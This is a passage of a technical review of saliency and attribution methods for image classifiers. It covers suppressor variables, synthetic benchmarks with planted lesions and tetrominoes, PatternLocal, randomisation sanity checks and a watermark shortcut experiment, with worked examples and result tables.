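*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on 100 synthetic datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The two classes differed in the upper left and lower left corners. A second pattern, unrelated to the class, varied from image to image in the upper left and upper right corners, and every pixel also contained correlated noise. The upper right corner was thus a suppressor, which a classifier could use to remove the second pattern from the upper left.

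They trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate at the strongest signal level, and tested whether each method's map gave higher scores to the pixels that carried the class signal. They measured this with an AUC computed over pixels, with signal pixels as the positive cases. LIME levelled off at about 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle a pixel's values among the images and record the loss of performance. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The pattern and two related methods for neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, approached 1.

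In the example maps averaged over many images, LRP and the shuffling methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contained no class signal, than to the lower left, which contained the signal without the second pattern. When Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left, so that every signal pixel also contained the second pattern, the methods were even worse at rejecting suppressors. According to the caption for one example image, SHAP also marked the right half, but the paper's text contradicts this.

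The comparison somewhat favours the pattern. The data were linear and Gaussian, which suits the pattern best, and Wilming and colleagues defined a correct map by association with the class, which is close to what the pattern measures. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also produced maps for single images that barely resembled those images and closely matched the average map, so a doctor would learn little from them about an individual patient.

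Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) question how serious the problem is in practice. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, they note that the examples of Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues have weak signals and strong noise. For their own test, they took a five-minute resting recording from electrodes in the brain of a patient with epilepsy, kept 38 usable channels, and added an artificial signal to some of them in one of two invented conditions. The noise kept its natural correlations, and they knew which channels carried the signal.

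With a weak signal, their two linear classifiers gave weight to channels without any added signal. These false positives were in most cases unlikely to rank among the ten highest channels, and they disappeared when the signal was strong. Testing each channel separately for a difference between conditions also produced false positives, but it did so when the signal was strong.

In the two-pixel example, the best weights stay in the ratio 1 to −0.8 however much the disease brightens the patch. But a stronger signal would leave little to gain from using the strip. If the disease changed the patch three times as much, the patch alone would give an accuracy of 99.9%. A trained classifier that can separate the classes without the suppressor may not learn to use it fully, which could explain why the false positives faded.

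A faint early tumour against dense tissue looks more like the weak-signal case, but that is an inference from simulations. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda used noise from a single patient, did not vary its spatial correlations, and say it is hard to know which case a real problem belongs to. Wilming and colleagues likewise say the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between applications. Suppressors require noise that neighbouring pixels share, and medical images certainly have it. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, create suppressors in synthetic images just by smoothing the background noise.

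### Is importance on the strip an error?

Critics of the popular methods say that it is, and base this on the statistical association property. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, define it as follows. An attribution method that gives feature $x_j$ the score $e_j$ has the SAP if

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y,$$

where $x_j \not\perp y$ means that the feature and the label are not statistically independent. The strip is independent of $y$, so any method that gives it importance fails. The condition runs in one direction only. A map may leave out features that are associated with the disease, and a completely blank map would pass. *Explainable AI needs formalization* accordingly calls the SAP necessary but not sufficient.

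The argument that maps should mark only features associated with the outcome starts from how people want to use maps. Developers want to find faults in models, scientists want to discover which variables are associated with a disease, and clinicians want to know what they might treat. Haufe and colleagues argue that each of these uses assumes that a marked feature has some association with the outcome. In their mammography example, a radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis if told it was based on tissue the radiologist also considered cancerous, but might dismiss the model if the map marked something known to be unrelated to cancer.

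Their deeper objection is that most methods examine the model but ignore its training data. Suppose that in another archive the noise in the two pixels is independent and the disease darkens the tissue at the second pixel, so that $x_2 = -0.8y + n_2$. The best weights are again $(1, -0.8)$, but the second pixel is now a sign of disease, whereas in the first archive it only measured exposure. A method that receives only the classifier and the film, such as the gradient, Integrated Gradients or LRP, cannot detect this difference and would produce the same map for the same film in both archives.

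A defender of the popular methods would reply that they aim to explain the model, and the model does use the strip. Editing the strip without touching the patch changes the output, and a map that left the strip blank would hide this. Sundararajan and colleagues require that a feature receive importance if an image and its baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. This requirement contradicts the SAP when the feature is a suppressor. Wilming and colleagues concede that knowing what influences the output may be useful for debugging, but consider it insufficient without knowledge of the data.

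It is useful for the map to mark the strip, because an engineer preparing to move the classifier to another hospital would want to know that the classifier uses it. At the new hospital, the strip's brightness may no longer vary with exposure in the lung, perhaps because different software processes the edges of the film. If the correlation falls to zero and nothing else changes, accuracy drops from 95% to about 78%, which is worse than the 84% the classifier would have had without the strip.

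The critics have a good argument about what it means to use a feature. In ordinary films from the first hospital, exposure changes the strip and the patch together. When it makes the strip brighter by 1, it makes the patch brighter by 0.8 on average, and the two changes cancel in the output. Across those films, the output is independent of the strip. Changing the strip alone creates a film that the normal process would rarely produce. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to count edits to a single pixel or the changes that actually occur together.

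In terms of the three questions about a map, the defenders ask which pixels the output depends on, and the critics ask which pixels are associated with the disease. Neither asks where the lesion is. For the patch all three answers agree, but they differ for the strip and for the hospital tag in the earlier example:

| Region | Does the output depend on it? | Is it associated with the label? | Is the lesion there? |
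|---|---|---|---|
| White patch in the lung | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strip of air used to correct exposure | Yes | No | No |
| Hospital tag that the network relies on | Yes | Yes, in the pooled archive | No |

Importance on the strip therefore correctly answers the first question but is a false positive for the second. *Explainable AI needs formalization* says that no single explanation can serve everyone. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs a complete list of the inputs the model uses, whereas a physician checking for confounded features needs to know what role each feature plays. The popular methods address the developer's question more directly, but physicians usually receive their results without being told this.

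The SAP does not rule out shortcuts, because a spurious cue is by definition associated with the label. It also considers each feature separately. Suppose a disease shows only as a difference in brightness between the two lungs. In sick patients, either lung is equally likely to be the brighter one. In healthy patients, the lungs match and are equally likely to be bright or dark. The brightness of one lung alone is then unrelated to the disease, so marking either lung would violate the SAP, even though the two together carry the whole sign. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that information can lie entirely in the dependencies between features and leave a definition for such cases to future work.

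### What a radiologist might conclude

A radiologist is unlikely to mistake a highlighted strip of air for disease, but could more easily misread a highlight on healthy tissue, such as the opposite lung, that the classifier uses to correct for exposure. The highlight looks like a second finding, so the radiologist may search for an abnormality there or order another scan. Wilming and colleagues give a similar example without images. If a blood marker has a different normal level in men and women, a classifier can use the patient's sex to correct for the difference. A clinician who sees sex marked as important may then wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

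A radiologist who knows that the highlighted tissue is healthy may make the opposite mistake and reject the classifier, thinking that the network has learned a shortcut, as it had in the COVID-19 films. But removing the strip from the two-pixel classifier would raise its error rate from about 5% to 16% on films like those it trained on.

The sign of the score can also mislead. In the film with $x = (1.5, 1.0)$, learning the strip's brightness raises the probability of disease from 95.3%, given the patch alone, to 98.0%. Yet the strip scores −0.8, which looks like evidence against disease. The probability rises because, given the strip, we can estimate that exposure contributes about 0.8 of the patch's brightness of 1.5. The remaining 0.7 has less noise than the original value and is much easier to explain if the patient is sick. The negative score means only that the output is lower than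 it would have been with the same patch and an average strip.

Trusting only the highest-ranked regions does not solve the problem. On a film with $x = (0.5, -1.0)$, Integrated Gradients gives the patch 0.5 and the strip 0.8, so the map marks the strip, which shows only dark air, as the strongest evidence for disease.

Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that an ordinary map marks and that are associated with the diagnosis in the data. This keeps the patch and removes the strip for the two-pixel classifier, but it would still keep the tag in the pooled archive from the two hospitals.

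## What do images with planted signals show about noise?

On a real film, nobody can list every pixel associated with the disease. A radiologist can outline a tumour, but the disease may also change tissue outside the outline. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, add that experts may overlook a sign that a network has found, or may themselves rely on a confounder. A good attribution map could therefore look wrong when compared with their outlines.

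Researchers therefore make images in which they know which pixels contain information about the label. They take a background unrelated to the label and add a signal that depends only on the label. The pixels they change form the ground-truth mask. If the two classes are equally common, a classifier that ignores the planted signal will be right half the time, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using it. The mask does not show how much of the signal the network uses, or whether the network also uses surrounding pixels as suppressors.

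When the signal's position varies between images, a pixel can be associated with the label across the dataset without being part of the signal in a given image. For example, if only sick patients have lesions and a lesion can appear anywhere in the brain, every brain pixel is associated with the label, but the mask for one image contains only the pixels in that patient's lesions.

### Scoring a map against a mask

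Let the mask $M$ contain $k$ pixels, and let $|s_i|$ be the size of the map's score for pixel $i$. Precision is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask. Importance mass accuracy (IMA) is the share of the map's total importance that falls there:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|\mathrm{Top}_k(s) \cap M|}{k}, \qquad \text{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Unlike those two scores, the earth mover's distance (EMD) distinguishes a near miss from a highlight at the far end of the image. It is the least work needed to move the map's attribution into the shape of the mask, where work is the amount moved times the distance, divided by the largest distance between any two pixels. Some papers subtract the result from 1 so that higher is better.

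### The same lesions on two backgrounds

In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) placed the same lesions on two types of background. One was Perlin noise, a cloudy computer-generated texture, cut to the outline of a brain. The other was a real MRI slice from the Human Connectome Project, an archive of brain scans. One class of images had no lesions, and the other had two round ones, each 10 pixels across, in the upper half of the image.

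For each background, they used 42,000 images for training, 6,000 for validation and 12,000 for testing. They trained three networks on each background, with an average accuracy of 98.3% on the noise and 94.2% on the MRI slices, and made maps with the best network for each. They compared eight methods, including the gradient, two forms of LRP, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation. DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation are variants of the gradient that drop negative values on the way back through the network.

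The gradient and the basic form of LRP gave clearer, sparser maps on the MRI slices than on the noise, while Guided Backpropagation and PatternAttribution gave clearer maps on the noise. Guided Backpropagation, DeConvNet and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background. PatternNet's strong performance in the linear test with 8 by 8 images did not carry over.

In images without lesions, the gradient, basic LRP and PatternAttribution also marked spots that looked like lesions, mostly on the MRI slices. Budding and colleagues calculated scores only for 200 images that contained lesions, because the scores need a mask with some signal in it, so these false lesions did not lower the methods' scores.

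Nearly every map had a misleadingly high AUC over pixels, because the two lesions cover only about 157 of 26,880 pixels. A map that ranked 1,000 background pixels first and the lesions next would still have an AUC of 0.96, even though none of its top 157 pixels lay in a lesion. Budding and colleagues trusted average precision and precision at a threshold that excludes 99% of the background more. On these measures, the gradient did relatively well on both backgrounds, and PatternNet did better on the noise than on the MRI slices.

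They conclude that the background affects the quality of the maps. However, each background had its own set of training images, and networks trained on the two sets reached different accuracies. Some of the difference between the maps may therefore come from what the networks learned. The maps came from only one network per background, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of the background itself.

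### XAI-TRIS and correlated noise

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) also found that scores fell for all the methods it tested when natural images replaced a plain black background. But a photograph differs from a black square in many ways at once. The XAI-TRIS benchmark changes the correlation between pixels more directly. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe its images, which measure 64 by 64 pixels, as a weighted sum:

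$$x = \alpha\, R(H(a)) + (1-\alpha)\, G(\eta)$$

Here $a$ is a tetromino, a shape made of four square blocks, as in Tetris. $H$ blurs its edges, and $R$ either leaves it in place or moves and rotates it at random. The background $\eta$ is random noise, and $G$ either leaves it unchanged (white noise) or smooths it (correlated noise). A third version uses ImageNet photographs instead of noise. The program scales both parts to the same overall size before mixing them, so at $\alpha = 0.2$ the signal has a quarter of the background's weight.

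Smoothing creates suppressors because it replaces each noise value with a weighted average of its neighbours. Two nearby pixels then share much of the same noise. For Gaussian smoothing with a width of $\sigma$ pixels, the correlation between two pixels at distance $d$ is

$$\rho(d) = e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}$$

away from the image's edges. XAI-TRIS uses $\sigma = 10$, so pixels 10 pixels apart have a correlation of 0.78, almost the same as the 0.8 between the lung patch and the strip of air. At 30 pixels it falls to 0.11. A network can therefore use pixels just outside the tetromino to estimate and subtract the noise inside it. In white noise, the outside pixels contain no information about the noise inside, so they are useless for this.

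There are four classification problems, each with all three backgrounds:

- In LIN, a T shape near the top left indicates one class and an L shape near the bottom right indicates the other.
- MULT uses the same shapes but multiplies them into the background instead of adding them. With noise that averages zero, this changes how strongly the pixels vary within the shape but not their average brightness, so a linear classifier cannot detect it.
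- In RIGID, the shapes move and rotate.
- In XOR, every image contains both shapes. In one class they are both brighter or both darker than the background, and in the other class one is brighter and one is darker.

Neither shape in XOR predicts the class on its own, just as neither lung did in the earlier example. The mask still includes both shapes, so a map that matched it perfectly would violate the SAP.

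The benchmark's developers, Clark and colleagues, tested up to 16 methods on a linear classifier and two kinds of neural network. They compared the methods with simple baselines, including the Sobel and Laplace filters, which mark places where brightness changes sharply and need no trained model. They reported that the methods often struggled to beat random baselines and could do worse than the edge filters. Correlated noise lowered the methods' scores, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. Networks that predicted equally well produced different maps.

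A later experiment changed the correlation gradually. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, by Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, replaces the background with

$$\beta\, G(\eta_1) + (1-\beta)\,\eta_2,$$

so that $\beta = 0$ gives pure white noise and $\beta = 1$ pure correlated noise. On XOR images with $\alpha = 0.2$, every method got worse as $\beta$ rose except PatternLocal, the one they were proposing. This is better evidence that correlation matters than a comparison of two unrelated backgrounds, although it comes from tiny images (8 by 8 pixels) with an artificial signal.

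The edge filters do well partly because of the shapes. A tetromino has straight, fairly sharp sides, which stand out against a smooth background but less against white noise, which has sharp changes everywhere. In the example maps that Gjølbye and colleagues show, the filters perform about as well as the other methods only for moving shapes on correlated noise. The filters are also at a disadvantage on LIN because the mask includes both places where a shape could appear, since a missing T is as informative as an L, and an edge filter can't find a shape that isn't there.

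EXACT, short for Explainable AI Comparison Toolkit, is a platform for extending such comparisons to new methods. Researchers upload the code for an attribution method, and the platform runs it on a fixed trained network with private test images and posts the scores on a leaderboard. Fixing the network matters because its accuracy affects the quality of the maps. Clark and colleagues planned to include the lesion MRI benchmark described below, the linear dataset with an overlapping distractor pattern, and XAI-TRIS, but they had tested only XAI-TRIS when they described the prototype.

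### Planted lesions and pre-training

Medical images are scarce, so developers often take a network already trained on another task (pre-training) and adapt it with a smaller set of medical images (fine-tuning). In the journal version of their paper, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) tested whether the original task affects the attribution maps.

Their backgrounds were brain slices from 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. They generated blobs by smoothing and thresholding random noise, then sorted them by compactness,

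$$c = \frac{4\pi \times \text{area}}{\text{perimeter}^2},$$

which is 1 for a circle and 0.79 for a square. Blobs above 0.8 counted as regular lesions and blobs below 0.4 as irregular ones. Each slice received three to five lesions of one type at random places in the brain, and the network had to tell which type it was. Putting lesions in both classes avoided the problem of deciding what a correct map of a healthy brain should mark.

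All the networks used the VGG-16 architecture. Some had first trained on ImageNet photographs, others on MRI slices from the same archive to tell women's brains from men's. Oliveira and colleagues then fine-tuned only the first block of layers, or the first two, and so on up to the whole network. They trained 15 networks for each setting and kept the most accurate (three according to the text, five according to a figure caption). The scores come from the 2,371 test slices that all of these networks classified correctly.

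The networks pre-trained on ImageNet were more accurate than those pre-trained on MRI, but their attribution maps were often worse. When one or two blocks were fine-tuned, the ImageNet networks' maps had lower precision for every attribution method. The gap was especially large for Deconvolution (which Budding and colleagues call DeConvNet) and, to a lesser extent, Guided Backpropagation. Both methods had also reproduced the background in the earlier experiment. On the ImageNet networks, Deconvolution tended to highlight a regular grid roughly in the shape of the brain. Pre-training on MRI reduced this effect.

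More accurate networks generally had better maps, which could have hidden the effect of pre-training, so Oliveira and colleagues also compared networks with similar accuracy. In that comparison, pre-training on MRI gave better maps than pre-training on ImageNet for every attribution method. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked a network pre-trained on ImageNet and, at some levels of fine-tuning, got worse maps.

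They take the poor maps after light fine-tuning as evidence against the common view that photographs and medical images can share a network's first layers. But by their description, these networks had adapted their first layers to the lesions and kept the later ones from ImageNet, so the later layers are at least as likely to be the cause. The advantage of MRI pre-training may also be smaller in practice, because both tasks here used scans from the same archive. A hospital that pre-trains on another institution's scans would not have such a close match.

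More fine-tuning generally improved the maps, but for some methods the gain levelled off or slightly reversed. Individual maps ranged from very good to very poor even when the network's prediction was correct, so a method with a good average score can still produce a poor map for a particular patient.

### PatternLocal, step by step

PatternLocal adapts the activation pattern to single images and non-linear networks. It works as follows:

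1. Simplify the image, for example by dividing it into superpixels. Write $h(x)$ for the resulting list of features.
2. Use LIME or a similar method to fit a linear model to the network's behaviour near the image. Its coefficients, $w$, are what LIME would normally show.
3. Simplify the training images in the same way and calculate the linear model's output for each, $\tilde y = w^\top h(x)$.
4. Give the most weight to the training images that most resemble the patient's image.
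5. Score each feature by how it varies with $\tilde y$ over these weighted images.

With a common form of regularisation, the last step gives

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{near}}\big(h_j(x),\, \tilde y\big)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{near}}(\tilde y) + \lambda},$$

where "near" indicates the weighting and $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate. Apart from these two additions, it is the pattern formula for linear classifiers. Gjølbye and colleagues use $\tilde y$ instead of the true diagnosis so that the map still depends on the network.

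They illustrate the method with three features. Two hidden signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ determine the class through the sign of their product, and a disturbance $d$ affects every measurement:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, so $x_3$ is a suppressor. For an image with $x = (2.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, the gradient of this product is $(1, 2, 1)$, which gives the suppressor as much importance as $x_1$. If the variance of $d$ is $\sigma_d^2$, the covariance of $x_3$ with the linear model's output is

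$$\sigma_d^2\,(w_1 - w_2 + w_3) = \sigma_d^2\,(1 - 2 + 1) = 0.$$

PatternLocal therefore gives scores in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0.

This exact zero depends on a simplification in the derivation, which uses the covariances of the whole dataset even though the method weights images by similarity. The weighted covariances match these only when the weighting is broad. With Gaussian weighting of width 1, equal to the standard deviation of $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$, the scores are 0.58, 0.92 and 0.17, up to a common factor, so the suppressor regains some importance. With very narrow weighting, the scores return to the ratio of the original coefficients, because very similar images contain little information about how the noise in different features varies together.

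On the XOR and RIGID tasks in XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal did much better than the other attribution methods. But for moving shapes on correlated noise, it did about as well as the edge filters or worse.

The results are less favourable on a smaller version of the lesion MRI dataset, which had 7,500 slices of 128 by 128 pixels, a third of them for training. The table gives errors, so lower is better. The "outside" columns show the share of importance that fell outside the lesions, and the last two columns include only scores above 0.9, where the maximum is 1.

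| Method | EMD, whole map | Outside, whole map | EMD, above 0.9 | Outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

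On whole maps, PatternLocal did worse than every method except LIME. Its EMD corresponds to moving the importance by an average of about 30 pixels, compared with 18 for Integrated Gradients. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that moderately important superpixels inflate the error, and argue that it is more realistic to consider only the strongest highlights. When only the parts of each map above a threshold of 0.9 were kept, PatternLocal had the lowest EMD. Integrated Gradients still put less of its importance outside the lesions on average, though its results varied greatly between slices.

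These numbers don't fully support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. The paper reports results at only one threshold, which treats the methods differently because it keeps whole patches of a superpixel map but perhaps only a handful of pixels from a gradient map. Every slice had at least three lesions, but PatternLocal kept an average of 2.5 superpixels per slice, so it probably left some lesions unmarked.

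Tuning may have helped PatternLocal too. For each dataset and network, Gjølbye and colleagues tried 200 combinations of settings and kept the one whose maps best matched the masks on validation images. PatternLocal had four adjustable settings, while the gradient and the edge filters had none. Each search took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores, compared with 10 to 15 minutes on one core to train a classifier. A hospital has no such masks for its own images, so it would have to choose the settings another way.

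PatternLocal needs representative training images that resemble the patient's, and privacy rules may prevent access to them. It also assumes that a feature means roughly the same thing in every image, so that a superpixel over one part of the brain covers similar tissue in other patients. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this reasonable for medical images because hospitals use standard views. But lesions can appear in different places. If few training slices have a lesion where this patient has one, the covariance for that superpixel contains little information about lesions. This problem and the small training set of 2,500 slices may both have contributed to the weak MRI results.

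### Are planted signals too easy?

A planted lesion may be brighter or have sharper edges than a real one, so a method could find it easily and still miss a faint tumour. XAI-TRIS deals with brightness by varying $\alpha$, and blurs the edges of its shapes. Budding and colleagues tapered the edges of their lesions but used a single intensity. Oliveira and colleagues blurred the edges slightly and kept their brightness parameter at one value.

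On the lesion MRI slices, the edge filters' strongest responses fell almost entirely outside the lesions, so the lesions were not the sharpest structures in the images. On moving tetrominoes in smooth noise, an edge filter can match the best attribution method, so a high score there is weak evidence that a map reflects what the network learned.

The lesion slices still differ from clinical scans. Their lesions imitate white matter hyperintensities, areas of damage that are common in ageing brains. Real ones usually look bright on T2-weighted scans, but they look normal or dark on T1-weighted scans like these. Oliveira and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction between round and elongated lesions has no immediate physiological basis.

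It is also unclear how much suppression the slices contain. Oliveira and colleagues describe multiplying the lesions into the brain slice, but Gjølbye and colleagues give the formula $B(1-L) + 0.5L$, where $B$ is the slice and $L$ is 1 inside a lesion. If that formula is exact, a lesion pixel has a brightness of 0.5 whatever tissue lies beneath it, so no background noise remains there for a suppressor to remove.

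A network may use only part of a signal, even when the signal's location is known. Suppose a tetromino covers 256 pixels and a network relies on only one of its four blocks. A map that marks exactly that block is faithful, but its precision is little more than 0.25. Its IMA is 1 because none of its importance falls outside the mask. Clark and colleagues include IMA because it does not penalize a map for leaving out parts of the signal that the network did not use. But a map whose only highlighted pixel is inside the mask also scores 1.

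The design of the task can limit which parts of an image an accurate network could be using. In XOR, a network that looks at only one shape is right half the time, so an accurate network must use both, though perhaps only part of each. The lesion task constrains the network less, because one lesion is enough to reveal the type, and its outline may be enough to reveal its shape. The mask nevertheless includes every pixel of every lesion.

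In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan (2020) mark two regions in their synthetic images of cells. One covers the whole cell, and the other covers only the features that distinguish the classes. For example, three of their cell types differ only in the colour of a rectangular border, so the border is the distinguishing feature. Tjoa and Guan admit that these choices involve human judgement.

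*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) makes it easier to infer what the network depends on. It uses photographs of bird species that a network often confuses and adds artefacts that the network can exploit. If accuracy then rises well above what the network could achieve from the birds alone, it must be using the artefacts.

None of these designs stops a network from using suppressors outside the mask. Clark and colleagues say the network should ideally learn only from the planted signal, but they acknowledge that networks use other pixels too in practice. The benchmarks count it as an error when a map marks such a pixel, even if editing that pixel would change the output. White noise reduces this problem because pixels outside the shape don't help the network predict. On correlated noise, a method can score well by leaving out suppressors that the network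 uses.

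## Do maps show what the model learned or what stands out in the image?

An edge filter, which uses no network, did about as well as the best attribution method on moving tetrominoes in smooth noise. An attribution map might therefore depend more on the image than on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing this by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and seeing whether the map changes.

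### The randomised-weights test

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. In the randomised-weights test, researchers make a map for a trained network, replace the weights with random numbers, and make a second map for the same image. If the two maps are alike, the attribution method is insensitive to what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer after another, from the output down to the input. After each step, they measured how similar the map was to the original, partly by rank correlation, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels. Their networks classified everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, not medical images.

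In another version of the test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. They argue that if a map stays the same after someone randomly assigns diagnoses to CT scans, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. The signs of its scores became random almost as soon as the top layers did, but their sizes stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights.

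The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel value. With a black baseline, its score is roughly the pixel's brightness $x_i$ times a gradient $g_i$. If the gradients are random and equally variable everywhere, the average size of the score is

$$E\,|x_i g_i| = |x_i|\, E\,|g_i|,$$

which is proportional to brightness. The map is then a noisy copy of the image. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that the image dominates by multiplying it by random numbers in place of gradients.

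Edges can appear on the map without this multiplication. In a network with a single layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding filter units are active. Inside a uniform area, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, so the edge shows up on the map even if the filters are random.

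However, failing the test is not conclusive. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network's map may highlight it, which is also what a trained network's map should do. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks in which the correct map differs from the one a random network would give. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition. In another, they placed two photographs side by side and used only one to determine the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation marked the correct object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that the test's result depends on the task.

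Passing the randomisation test is only a weak guarantee, because a method that used the network's weights to generate a meaningless random pattern would always pass. Yona and Greenfeld also warn that the condition may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Researchers still draw stronger conclusions from it. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a great deal after randomisation, and suggests on this basis that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

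### One watermark, three kinds of training

A developer looking for shortcuts wants to know whether a trained network learned a particular cue, so the relevant comparison is between networks that learned the cue and networks that did not. Clark and colleagues made this comparison in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They laid a translucent white watermark, a logo with some text, over the upper part of some of the images. In the confounded version of the dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, and in a third version no image did.

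They divided each version into training and test images in five different ways and trained five networks on each division. All the networks had the same fairly small convolutional design. These are the average AUCs for telling dogs from cats:

| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
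| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. They did best when it predicted the animal and scored 0.13 lower when it no longer did. The balanced networks did equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and produced maps of both for every network. They measured the relative importance on the watermark (RIW). With $a_i$ for the score of pixel $i$, $W$ for the set of watermark pixels and $D$ for the number of pixels in the image,

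$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}.$$

A value of 1 means a watermark pixel gets as much importance as the average pixel. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, so a value of 2 means 24% of the map's importance falls on 12% of the image.

If the maps showed what the networks had learned, RIW should be high for the confounded networks and much lower for the others. The table gives average RIW for watermarked photographs, then the share of the variation in RIW that each of two factors explains: whether the photograph has a watermark (across all three kinds of training), and whether training was confounded or balanced.

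| Method | RIW, confounded | RIW, balanced | RIW, no watermarks in training | Explained by watermark in photograph | Explained by confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |
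| Laplace edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 39% | 0% |
| The photograph itself | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 51% | 0% |

Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP using gradients, and LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are variants of LRP. The last two rows don't depend on any network. In photographs without a watermark, the same area had an RIW between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method. Results were similar when the watermark appeared at random positions.

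Networks trained on images without watermarks had the highest scores, so a developer who judged reliance on a shortcut by the strength of the highlight would suspect the wrong networks.

The 2 to 3% figure somewhat understates the effect of learning the shortcut because the calculation pools photographs with and without the watermark, and the large difference between the two groups makes any other effect look small. For watermarked photographs alone, the reported averages and standard errors suggest that whether training was confounded or balanced explains roughly 10 to 20% of the variation for every method except Deconvolution. Adding the watermark also produced a larger increase in RIW in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones, 14% larger for Integrated Gradients and about 40% larger for LRP-αβ. But a developer with one network and one map has no balanced network for comparison,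 and a map with an RIW of 1.8 looks much like one with an RIW of 1.7.

### Bright pixels and high numbers

The watermark is bright and sharp-edged. To test whether the maps highlighted it for its brightness or its edges, Clark and colleagues inverted the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value instead of the brightest. The photographs look the same to a person, and networks trained on the inverted encoding performed equally well. An edge filter gives the same result for both encodings, apart from the sign.

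The watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered in Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε maps, regardless of how the network was trained. It did the same in Integrated Gradients maps for the confounded and balanced networks. So adding the watermark made the area look less important even in maps from networks that used it as a shortcut. The watermark still raised the area's importance in Deconvolution and LRP-αβ maps, which suggests that these two methods respond more to edges.

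The way the methods calculate scores explains much of the reversal. The watermark changes a brightness of $x$ to $1 - m(1-x)$, with $m$ between 0.2 and 0.4 in the logo and letters. At $m = 0.2$, a mid-grey pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in the usual encoding and from 0.5 to 0.1 in the inverted one. In a linear model with a baseline of zero and the same weight, the watermark multiplies the pixel's Integrated Gradients score by 1.8 in the usual encoding and by 0.2 in the inverted one. LRP-ε behaves similarly because, for common networks without constant terms, it equals the gradient times the input, as Adebayo and colleagues note.

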